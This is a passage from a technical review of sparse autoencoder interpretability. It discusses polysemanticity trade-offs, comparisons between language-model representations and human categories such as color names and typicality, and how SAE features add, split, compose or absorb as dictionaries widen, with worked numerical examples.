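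Independent additivity allows some dependence between features. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging related features in a tree, and argue that a reader can still understand each tree separately. A "bird" feature could then be active only when "animal" is, so the sender would specify whether "bird" is active only for inputs that involve an animal. If half of the inputs involve an animal and half of those involve a bird, this takes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits. Separate features for "bird" and "other animal" would take 1.62 bits, although their L0 would be 0.5 instead of 0.75. The difference is much smaller for rarer features. If animals appear in 10 percent of inputs and birds in 5 percent, the tree takes 0.569 bits and the separate features take 0.573.

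A tree also lets people choose between broad and narrow descriptions without training several dictionaries. In the online discussion, a reader asks whether one SAE might be best at a low number of bits and another at a high number. One of the authors expects so, at least when all features have the same precision, but has not tested this rigorously. The author would still prefer a single SAE, perhaps with a hierarchy, to several SAEs at different resolutions.

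### Short, accurate and mixed

If two concepts always occurred together, one feature for both would make the code shorter without making it less accurate. A reader would then see one feature where the model may have two separate concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that description length and accuracy are therefore not enough to judge an SAE. They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which measures how far features mix several concepts:

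$$P = \frac{(1 - s_1^2) + (1 - s_2^2) + \dots + (1 - s_m^2)}{m}$$

The dictionary has m features, and each s is the cosine similarity between one feature and the true concept it matches best. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature contributes 1 − s², so a feature that matches one concept exactly contributes 0. An equal mixture of two concepts at right angles has a similarity of about 0.71 to each, so it contributes 0.5. An equal mixture of three such concepts contributes about 0.67.

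This definition requires a list of the true concepts, and choosing that list already sets the level of detail. A feature for French legal text is half mixed if the list contains only "French" and "legal", but perfectly pure if it also contains "French legal text". P can show whether a dictionary matches a given set of concepts, but not whether the set is fine enough.

Mencattini and colleagues measure the length of the code by L0, which they call the rate R, and write D for the squared error. They first prove that a stricter limit on P can never lower the smallest possible R or D. This is true of any additional requirement, so it leaves open whether purity has a cost at all. To calculate the cost, they use a simplified model in which every SAE without mixed features obeys the law

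$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert c\rVert_0$$

The right-hand side is the average number of concepts present in an input. If it is 3 and the SAE activates features for 2 of them on average, each missing concept adds one unit of squared error, so D is 1. Without mixed features, the SAE can reduce this error only by activating more features. A mixed feature can remove two units of error at once when both of its concepts are present. If an SAE with mixed features reaches an error of 0.5 at the same L0 of 2, one without them needs an L0 of at least 2.5 to match it.

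The law makes strong assumptions. Each concept is either present at full strength or absent, and the concept directions have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The encoder and decoder have no constant offsets, every feature is a plain sum of true concepts, and the SAE never indicates a concept that is absent. The right-angle assumption is especially unrealistic because a 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 such directions. If that were enough for all of a model's concepts, there would be no superposition for an SAE to undo. Mencattini and colleagues also simulated 20 concepts in 6 dimensions, where they cannot all be at right angles, and purer features still came with a higher L0 or more error. The trade-off therefore seems to hold more widely than the exact law.

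They also calculate when mixing is worthwhile. Suppose there are three concepts but the dictionary has only two features, which can both be active at once. Without mixing, the best SAE leaves out the rarest concept. An SAE could instead mix that concept with one of the others, using a feature that is active only when both are present. This reduces the error if the rarer concept is present in more than half of the cases where the more common one is present.

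Mencattini and colleagues emphasize that this is a condition on co-occurrence, not correlation. If all three concepts are independent and each is present 60 percent of the time, their correlation is zero, but merging two of them still reduces the error from 0.6 to 0.48. The distinction matters less for rare concepts. If two concepts are each present 1 percent of the time, they meet the condition only if their correlation is about 0.5 or more.

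They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or error requires different training data rather than a better architecture. The three-concept example supports a less pessimistic conclusion, because its dictionary is too narrow. With a third feature and no tight limit on L0, merging would no longer reduce the error.

### Testing measures of interpretability

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so researchers replace P with substitute metrics. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine of these metrics on published SAEs for Google's Gemma. They compared pairs in which one SAE was at least as good as the other on both L0 and error, and better on at least one. According to their theory, the more efficient SAE should be at least as polysemantic as the other, so they counted the fraction of pairs that each metric ranked in the opposite order. A perfect metric would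 score 0, and a random one 0.5.

| Metric | SAEs with a fixed number of active features | SAEs with a sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by a language model (AutoInterp) | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Feature absorption | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Feature splitting | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Predicting known properties from a few features | 0.35 | 0.71 |

None of the nine metrics clearly passed. The ratings by a language model, which are by far the most expensive, did worst.

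This is weaker evidence against the metrics than it seems. The theorem describes the best possible SAE at each level of L0 and error, so it doesn't determine how two particular SAEs should compare. One SAE may be more efficient than another because it is wider or better trained, which could also make its features purer. That might explain why AutoInterp reversed nearly every pair in one group, which is hard to attribute to noise. The test also can't confirm a metric, since a metric could produce the expected order without measuring polysemanticity, as Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge.

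### Where dictionaries differ from vocabularies

The naming studies assign an accuracy to each word, but this is hard to do for a single SAE feature because an SAE uses many features at once. In the GPT-2 example, how much each of the 65 active features improves accuracy depends on the other 64. If two features point in similar directions, either may be useful alone, but using both may be only slightly more accurate than using one.

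An active feature also has a strength, which a single word lacks. By the bound, strengths account for 455 of the 1,405 bits in the GPT-2 example, and a person who reads only the labels of the active features misses this part of the message. For some features, the strength may be most of what matters, as when one direction represents how positive a review is. Fel and colleagues group directions into blocks, so that a feature can vary in several ways once it is active. For their vision model, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions.

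The listener also differs. These calculations measure the bits a decoder needs, and a decoder can use a direction in activation space without a label, but a person has to work out what a feature stands for, usually by looking at inputs that activate it. Two dictionaries with the same description length could therefore differ a great deal in how much a reader can learn from them.

Replacing the list of features with ordinary English doesn't solve this problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses one language model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The reconstructions account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance. The training objective rewards only reconstruction, so the text need not be readable or even related to the activation. To keep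 it readable, the researchers first trained both models on text summaries and added a penalty based on KL divergence. Some descriptions still contain false details. For example, the description for a text about a historical dynasty may mention a specific king who does not appear in the text. Such a description could help the second model rebuild the activation while misleading a person.

### Paying for the dictionary

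It is reasonable to leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary if its width is fixed and there is enough data. The decoder in the GPT-2 example has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, which take about 154 million bits to send at 8 bits each. Spread over a billion activations, this adds 0.15 bits per activation. Over 100,000 activations, it would add 1,536 bits per activation, more than the activation's own code.

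For a lookup table, however, the dictionary grows with the data. The figure of 1,999 bits for identifying an input assumes a feature for every possible sequence. A table of only the billion activations in an actual dataset would need about 30 bits to identify one. Adding 7 bits for the strength brings the bound to 37 bits, far below the SAE's 1,405. But each entry takes 5,376 bits to send and is useful for only one activation, so the table is worse once we include the dictionary. Checking the error on new text would also show that the table fails to generalize. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend such a check for small datasets, and note in the online version that description length cannot always rule out extreme solutions.

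The bound also penalizes width only slightly in less extreme cases. Doubling the dictionary from 25,000 to 50,000 features adds just one bit for each active feature. The code becomes shorter if L0 falls from 65 to 62, even though there are twice as many features to interpret.

Some methods do include the dictionary. Fel and colleagues add a term for the dictionary, divided by the number of activations it serves, and another for correcting the remaining error. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for each feature to the training loss, based on the feature's strongest activation on any input. A feature that is active only once can therefore incur the same penalty as one that is always active.

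Another approach is to count features by how much the SAE uses them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* calculates each feature's share of the total activation strength and converts the entropy of these shares into a number of "effective features". Four features with equal shares count as 4, but if the shares are a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth, they count as about 3.4. On this measure, a very rare feature adds almost nothing to the size of a dictionary.

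A rare feature takes a human reader as much work to understand as a common one. The reader also sees far fewer activations than the billion that made the decoder seem to add little to the total. Someone who examines 100 activations with 65 active features each could encounter up to 6,500 different features and would have to learn what each one means.

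## Whether language models divide meanings as people do

People find a feature dictionary easier to read if its features match familiar categories, whatever goes on inside the model, which is reason enough to make features about as broad as human categories. The case would be stronger if the model made much the same distinctions as people, because features of that breadth would then also describe the model accurately. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from the vectors that models assign to words and from the names they give to colors and pictures. Few studies compare SAE features with human categories directly, and those are recent.

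### Word vectors and human categories

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people how typical various things were of their categories. An orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized three of these studies, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and used the data to test more than 40 language models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

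For each item, Shani and colleagues took the model's embeddings of the word, which are lists of numbers, like activations. One embedding comes from the model's input table and is the same in every sentence. The others come from later layers, after the model has processed a short sentence such as "This is a robin." They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group items with similar embeddings. They compared these clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

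The input embeddings scored about 0.45 on average, and the best layer of each model about 0.55. Size mattered little for English words. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and did at least as well as models a hundred times larger. In OLMo-7B, a model with published training checkpoints, AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. Over the next 400,000 steps, the best-matching layer moved from the 29th to the 23rd. An SAE usually reads a single layer, so anyone using one to find human-like categories has to choose the layer as well as the width.

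This is good evidence that models group words roughly as people do when the number of groups is fixed in advance. But Shani and colleagues set the number of clusters equal to the number of human categories, so the test can't show whether that level of detail fits the models better than a finer or coarser one. Some of the categories, such as furniture, are also broader than the basic level.

Within categories, the agreement is much weaker. Shani and colleagues ranked the items in each category by how similar their embeddings are to that of the category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings of typicality. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models. The layers that separated the categories best correlated less with the ratings than the input embeddings did. A model may therefore group robins with penguins without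 representing robins as more typical birds, although it could also represent typicality in a way that similarity to the category's name doesn't capture.

### Whether people or models compress more

Shani and colleagues also compared how well people and models balance compression against meaning. They used this score, where lower is better:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar{e}_c\rVert^2$$

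The first term is complexity in bits, as in the color studies. The second, distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the center of its category. With β set to 1, every model's clusters scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, whereas people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance.

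This result may only appear to contradict the naming studies, which found human vocabularies close to optimal, since the two scores measure different things. Unlike the color measure, Shani and colleagues' score has no listener and no need distribution, so it weights every item equally. They say they lack an external variable to define what is relevant, and they use closeness in the embedding space instead.

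That choice favors the models. K-means looks for clusters that make the distortion small, so its clusters have an advantage over any grouping that comes from elsewhere. Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 5 and seal at 6. K-means with two clusters puts the penguin with the seal, while people put it with the birds:

| Grouping | Complexity (bits) | Distortion | Score | Score if all distances are a tenth as large |
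|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow, penguin and seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Three birds, seal alone | 0.81 | 3.5 | 4.31 | 0.85 |

The human grouping takes fewer bits, so it compresses more, but it scores worse. If we divide all the distances by ten, which doesn't change which animals are most alike, the human grouping scores better. So a low score doesn't necessarily mean more compression, and β = 1 means something different for each model unless their embeddings share a scale.

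When Zaslavsky and colleagues based the similarity space on how people sorted household containers, the container names came close to the optimum. Shani and colleagues' finding may therefore reflect a difference between human and model similarity spaces more than in how much people and models compress.

### Color names from language models

In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) applied the original color measure, including its need distribution and ideal listener, to language models. They showed 39 models the 330 chips of the World Color Survey one at a time, usually as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. For each chip, the model had to choose from fourteen English color terms.

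Many models did poorly, and their vocabularies were often simpler than that of English speakers. Gemini 2.0 and the larger Gemma 3 came close to English in both their categories and their position near the efficiency curve. Some others produced sensible categories that differed from those of English. Olmo 2, for instance, divided the colors somewhat like speakers of Mayoruna, an Amazonian language. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may not have the same failures.

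The results depended on how the researchers presented the colors. When they gave the four best models CIELAB coordinates, the categories became noisy and matched English badly, perhaps because such coordinates are rare in the training text. Olmo 2 improved only slightly during its long first stage of training, then improved sharply after 1,000 steps of a second stage that included examples of following instructions. Such a short stretch of training seems more likely to have changed how the model answers questions than how it represents color.

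A model could do well on this task by repeating what English texts say about colors. To test for a more general tendency, Imel and Zaslavsky simulated cultural transmission with four of the larger models. Each chain started with colors randomly paired with made-up words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu", with six examples per allowed word. The prompt gave the colors as numbers and didn't identify them as colors, though a model might recognize the format. After seeing the examples, the model named all 330 chips, and a random sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation. This continued for up to 13 generations.

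All four models' vocabularies became more efficient and more like human ones, and approached the curve after about four generations. Only Gemini covered the range of complexity found in human languages, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen settled at the simpler end. Four smaller models did much worse, and 19 of their 20 chains collapsed into a single word.

Because similar colors have similar numbers, even a crude learner might develop compact categories. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore ran the same chains with a program that gives each color the label of the nearest example. With fourteen words allowed, Gemini's final vocabularies were more efficient and more human-like than the program's, but those of the other three models matched human languages less well than the program's did. Shifting the final categories along the hue dimension made Gemini's vocabularies clearly less efficient, while the results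 for the other models were inconclusive.

The study is the best evidence so far that a language model can develop efficient, human-like categories without copying them. It is weaker evidence about the level of detail, because the fourteen terms permitted in the English task limit complexity to 3.8 bits, and the transmission experiment also fixes the maximum number of words. The setup also affects the outcome: vocabularies collapsed more often when the prompt didn't include the model's ten most recent answers. Gemini's wider range may therefore reflect how well it can use dozens of examples at once more than how finely it represents color.

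### Everyday names for pictures

Models that accept images also tend to use the names people prefer. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, showed 50 pictures from each of 565 basic categories to Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo and asked them to describe the main subject "in minimal words". The basic name appeared in 60 percent of Llama's answers and 52 percent of Molmo's. Both models used basic names slightly more often for living things than for other objects, as people do.

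Sawyer and colleagues then asked the models to name the relevant kind of expert, claim to be one, and describe the picture again. The rates fell to 54 and 49 percent. The researchers compare this drop to human experts' shift toward specific names.

But the method only checks whether the basic word occurs in the answer. If the word is missing, the model may have used a more specific name, a more general one or a synonym, or made a mistake. The more specific "passenger airplane" would count as basic if the category is "airplane". The expert prompt also used up part of a 30-token limit before the description began, which could lower the rate by itself. Sawyer and colleagues take 50 percent as the threshold for a human-like preference, but this is a rough lower bound that does not come from measuring how people describe the same pictures. Still, the study suggests that these models often favor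 everyday names, as expected of systems trained on human text.

### What names reveal about activations

A birdwatcher who recognizes a robin may still say "look at that bird". Similarly, a model that answers "dog" may have information about the dog's breed, fur color and posture in its activations, and may need all of it for the next question. A model that reliably gives two pictures different names must have activations that differ somewhere, but when it gives them the same name, we learn very little about how finely it distinguishes them.

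Naming also imposes boundaries that the activations may lack. A model has to switch from "blue" to "green" somewhere, even if it represents hue continuously. Clustering also imposes boundaries on embeddings, because k-means returns as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not there are gaps between them. A model's names and clusters could therefore resemble people's even if its features are much narrower than human categories or cut across them.

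### SAE features against human categories

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated the tests of Shani and colleagues on published SAEs. For each word, they recorded which features were active, but not how strongly. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. For example, if "robin" and "sparrow" each activate 100 features and share 40, their similarity is 40/160, or 0.25. They then clustered the words and calculated AMI as before.

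These are the best scores over all layers for Google's Gemma 3 models, using dictionaries with a target L0 of 60 to 150:

| Model size (parameters) | Activations without an SAE | 16,000 features | 262,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 1 billion | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 4 billion | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 12 billion | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 27 billion | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

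Each of the three columns averages about 0.45. The SAE features match human categories about as well as the activations they came from, and a dictionary sixteen times as wide does no better or worse overall. For GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1, the SAEs do clearly worse than the activations, and quadrupling the width also makes almost no difference.

Sparsity seems to matter more. In the Gemma dictionaries with an L0 of 10 to 20, the average falls to between 0.38 and 0.39 at both widths. The drop may be partly due to the similarity measure, which has fewer features to compare when the code is sparser.

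If human categories could indicate the right width, the match might peak at some width. Two widths per model are too few to rule out a peak between them. The number of clusters was again fixed in advance, and the overlap of whole sets can hide what a single feature does. For example, a dictionary might contain an excellent "bird" feature that barely affects the result because dozens of other features are active at the same time.

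The typicality results were no better than before. The overlap between an item's features and those of its category's name was essentially unrelated to people's typicality ratings. It followed the similarities in the model's own activations much more closely, at least at the same layer. The absolute numbers call for some caution, because Bolik and colleagues got an AMI of only about 0.1 for input embeddings, while Shani and colleagues got 0.45 on the same words. The two groups used different clustering methods and partly different models, but it isn't clear that this explains such a large gap.

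In their second experiment, Bolik and colleagues found a more basic difference between features and words. The word "shovel" applies to a yellow shovel as much as to any other, but adding an adjective changes which features are active on the noun. They compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the noun's original features switched off, and more switched off as the number of adjectives grew.

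In artificial data where concepts combine by simple addition, sufficiently wide SAEs kept most of the expected features, so SAEs don't inevitably lose them. One possible cause of the losses is feature absorption, in which a broad feature stops firing on cases that a narrower one covers. But SAEs designed to reduce absorption had similar losses, so absorption probably isn't the whole explanation. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, which suggests that the model had represented the information but no longer did so in the same form. Whatever the cause, many features that fire on "shovel" cover only some of the contexts in which the word applies.

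Human categories also nest, so every sparrow is a bird and an animal. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested whether SAE features for images nest in the same way, so that a broad "tennis" feature is active whenever a narrower "tennis racket" feature is. They found that the features provide a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that absorption often breaks the link between broad and narrow features. In a milder form of absorption, the broad feature stays active but weakens as the narrow one gets stronger.

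Another option is to build human categories into the dictionary. *TaxoSAE* (2026) trains stacked SAEs with an additional loss that aligns their features with a given taxonomy. On two small English taxonomies, each with three levels and at most 18 categories at the bottom, this method read out categories more accurately and controlled the model more precisely than the comparison methods. It also placed concepts that were absent from training under a suitable broader category. Such a dictionary could be useful to people who already know which distinctions they need. But its levels come from the taxonomy, so its success doesn't show that the model would divide concepts at the same levels.

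## What happens to features as the dictionary grows

A wider dictionary can differ from a narrower one in four ways:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Addition: a missing concept gets a feature | The wider dictionary has a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the narrower one has nothing like it |
| Splitting: several narrow features replace a broad one | One feature for base64 text gives way to separate ones for its letters and digits |
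| Composition: one feature stands for a combination of separate concepts | "Blue" and "square" give way to "blue square" |
| Absorption: a narrow feature takes over cases from a broad one | The feature for words that start with S stays silent on "short", which has a feature of its own |

Addition is a good reason to use a wider dictionary. Splitting can help or hinder, depending on how much detail a task needs. Composition and absorption make the code sparser without adding information, and they can mislead people who rely on the features' labels.

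### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find out how much of a larger dictionary is new. They applied it to eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, which double in size from 768 to 98,304 features, and to two for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

Because an SAE adds up its active features, researchers can take a feature from a larger dictionary and add it to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the smaller dictionary lacked that information, and Leask and colleagues call the feature novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had the information and now includes it twice, and they call the feature a reconstruction feature. Reconstruction features can replace similar features in the smaller dictionary.

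Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified features by cosine similarity. A feature counts as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. They chose both thresholds after exploratory tests of which features lowered the error.

By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features (43 percent) in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary are novel compared with the smallest. When two dictionaries have the same width, only about 6 percent of features lack a counterpart. One of the novel features responds to "make sure". Its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs that activate this feature, the smaller dictionary's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger dictionary's error also rises on these inputs, but only half as much.

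Adding all the novel features to the smallest dictionary lowers its error by almost 10 percent. The two dictionaries' errors differ by 18 percent, so missing information seems to account for about half of that difference.

Adding novel features increases L0 because more features are then active on each input. Swapping in the reconstruction features almost always lowers it, since the larger dictionary represents the same information more sparsely. The two effects nearly cancel, so L0 stays between 42 and 44 as the dictionary grows from 3,072 to 98,304 features, while the error falls from 1.89 to 1.14.

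Leask and colleagues conclude that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. The error was still falling at the largest width they tried, so even that dictionary may be incomplete. But we can't tell from the falling error how many concepts are missing, because a larger dictionary can also reduce the error by representing more precisely the concepts that smaller ones already cover.

### Blue squares

Leask and colleagues explain composition with an example in which a model represents an object's color and shape separately, and each has three possible values. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each color and one for each shape, with two active for any object. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination of color and shape, with only one active for any object.

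If the directions for colors and shapes have length 1 and are at right angles, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

| | Separate features | Combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 6 | 9 |
| Active per object | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths | 2 | 1.41 |
| Features after adding three sizes | 9 | 27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every object perfectly. As with the tens and units of numbers, the sparsity penalty favors the combined features, even though they contain no new information. Each additional attribute also multiplies the number of combinations, so a dictionary could use a lot of width this way.

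Composition is easy to mistake for splitting. A researcher who follows only the "blue" feature will think it has split into blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles. The researcher can recognize composition only by also following "square" and finding "blue square" among its successors. Leask and colleagues found such cases in real dictionaries, where one feature in the larger dictionary closely resembled several in the smaller one.

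The example also shows a weakness of the 0.7 threshold. "Blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 to both "blue" and "square", so it barely counts as a reconstruction feature. A combination of three concepts would have a similarity of only 0.58 to each and would count as novel, even if the smaller dictionary already contained all three. Some of the 657 novel features may therefore be compositions, but they can't all be, because adding them lowered the error.

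Composed features can also take the place of features for concepts the dictionary still lacks. Suppose the penalty coefficient λ is 0.1 and 5 percent of inputs contain a blue square. A "blue square" feature lowers the sum of strengths by 0.59 on those inputs, which reduces the average loss by 0.59 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.003. A feature for a missing concept removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1, so it reduces the loss by 0.9 each time the concept appears. If the concept appears in fewer than about 1 in 300 inputs, the "blue square" feature reduces the average loss more.

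### The parts of "Einstein"

If large dictionaries contain many compositions, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 feature directions of the GPT-2 dictionary, and it rewrites each direction as a sum of about 4 parts on average, drawn from a set of 2,304.

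The feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The parts of the feature for the Android operating system include ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether such parts are informative, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

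The parts also resemble the features of a much smaller ordinary SAE. When the researchers replaced each part with the most similar feature from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. They conclude that features in large dictionaries are often not atomic.

This is good evidence that many of these features share components, but weaker evidence that the model itself builds "Einstein" from those components. The meta-SAE accounts for only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A model might also give related concepts similar directions without building one from the others. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not identify the model's own units.

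### A feature for S that misses "short"

Absorption is harder to notice than composition because the broad feature remains in the dictionary and still seems to have a clear meaning. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it using the task of naming a word's first letter, which has an obvious right answer. They mostly used Gemma 2 2B and publicly available SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter directly from the model's activations.

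One dictionary of 16,000 features has a feature that seems to detect words starting with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe recognizes its first letter. A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction for S as the main S feature's direction is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much information about the letter.

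Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by turning features off. Turning off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. When they removed the S component from the feature's direction before turning the feature off, there was no significant effect. So the "short" feature carries the information that the word starts with S.

To look for such cases automatically, they used three steps:

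1. For each letter, they found the feature that best identifies it and added others only if they clearly improved the result. This allows for ordinary splitting, as when one feature detects a capital L and another a lowercase l.
2. They collected the words on which all these features were silent but the probe was right.
3. For each of these words, they estimated how much every active feature contributes to the model's answer. They counted a case of absorption if one feature mattered far more than any other and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's.

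The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their test probably misses many cases, because it requires that the main features not activate at all and that a single other feature take over. The test also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

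Absorption would matter to anyone who uses a feature to detect something important, such as deception, because a feature's label usually comes from the inputs that activate it most, and those inputs don't show which cases it misses. Similarly, people usually call a square a square, not a rectangle, so a record of when they say "rectangle" would suggest that squares aren't rectangles. We can ask people whether a square is a rectangle, but we can't learn from a feature's activations why it misses a case.

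### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose a broad concept is present in 25 percent of inputs, and a narrow one in 5 percent, always together with the broad one. With a separate feature for each, the feature strengths sum to 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 on average. Now suppose the narrow feature's direction also includes the broad concept, and the broad feature is inactive whenever the narrow one is active. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the average sum falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

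Chanin and colleagues prove this more generally. If δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, then

$$\text{average sum of strengths} = p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{broad only}}$$

The sum falls steadily as δ rises, so more absorption always lowers the penalty. In the proof, the narrow feature's direction grows longer as it absorbs the broad concept. If all directions have a fixed length, as in many SAEs, the narrow feature has to fire at 1.41 instead of 1, and the average is then 0.27, still below 0.30.

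When Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data with these frequencies, absorption appeared as predicted. It disappeared when the concepts were independent. Imperfect nesting still produced partial absorption. When the narrow concept appeared without the broad one 5 percent of the time, the broad feature fired on the shared cases only about two-thirds as strongly as usual.

A small dictionary has no feature for "short" that could absorb anything, so we would expect absorption to become more common as dictionaries grow. But the evidence is mixed. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a similar first-letter test on GPT-2 Small. The table shows how often the main features were silent while another feature took over. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of features active on every input, while BatchTopK SAEs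 fix only the average number:

| Width | TopK, L0 of 60 | TopK, L0 of 240 | BatchTopK, L0 of 60 | BatchTopK, L0 of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 17.0% | 11.1% | 20.7% | 32.6% |
| 24,576 | 22.0% | 17.8% | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| 49,152 | 25.5% | 16.0% | 19.0% | 33.6% |

The TopK results mostly fit the pattern Chanin and colleagues found. The BatchTopK results show no clear trend with width, and absorption is more common in the less sparse dictionaries. So the proof explains why absorption can lower the loss, but it doesn't predict how much of it a particular SAE will have.

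Chanin and colleagues also tried to make the model name a different first letter for a word by switching off one letter's feature and switching on another's. This worked better with a dictionary of 16,000 features than with one of 65,000.

### Rings, curves and quantities without natural units

The examples so far involve concepts that are either present or absent. Models also represent quantities such as age, and it is less clear what a single feature should cover for these. Dalili and Mahdavi found that the language model Mistral-7B arranges the days of the week in a ring, the months in another ring, and ages along a curve. Moving an activation around a ring changed which day or month the model predicted, so the arrangement affects the model's behavior. They also mention colors as an example of a circular representation.

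Suppose an SAE has to represent every point on a circle of radius 1 with only one feature active at a time. Each feature then covers a slice of the circle, and the error is largest at the edges of the slice. The SAE needs 32 evenly spaced features to keep the error below 0.1, 63 to keep it below 0.05, and 315 to keep it below 0.01. Covering a shape with narrow features like this is called tiling.

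Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this result. If a concept varies in d dimensions and at most k features can be active for it, where k is less than d, then the number of features N satisfies

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

Here t is the radius, ε is the largest acceptable error, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. For a circle with one active feature, the exponent is 1, so halving the error requires about twice as many features. For a sphere, which takes up three dimensions, the exponent is 2, and halving the error requires about four times as many.

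If two features can be active at once, four directions are enough to reconstruct a circle perfectly: up, down, left and right. But the sparsity penalty still rewards additional ones, because a feature that points straight at an activation needs less strength than two features combined. Here is the average sum of strengths for evenly spaced directions when the reconstruction is perfect:

| Directions | Average sum of strengths |
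|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.006 |

The average approaches 1 but never reaches it, so finer tiling always lowers the penalty a little. In that sense, a circle has no natural number of features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until the dictionaries had dozens of features.

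### Whether tiling crowds out other concepts

Michaud and colleagues worry that tiling could use up most of a large dictionary. They treat training as allocating features to concepts. If every concept is either present or absent, each new feature goes to the most common concept that doesn't have one yet, so doubling the number of features doubles the number of concepts found. But training can keep assigning features to a common concept with a continuous shape, because finer tiling continues to lower the loss.

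The result depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, and the loss on a concept with n features is proportional to $n^{-b}$. If b is smaller than a, the number of concepts found grows more slowly than the width N:

$$\text{concepts found} \propto N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$$

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many concepts. Even one continuous concept can greatly reduce the number found. In a simulation where only the most common concept had a continuous shape, a dictionary of 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

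Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models, and their experiments give some reason to doubt it. When they let the strength of a concept vary, so that the points filled a band instead of a thin circle, tiling stopped at about two features per dimension, or four for a circle.

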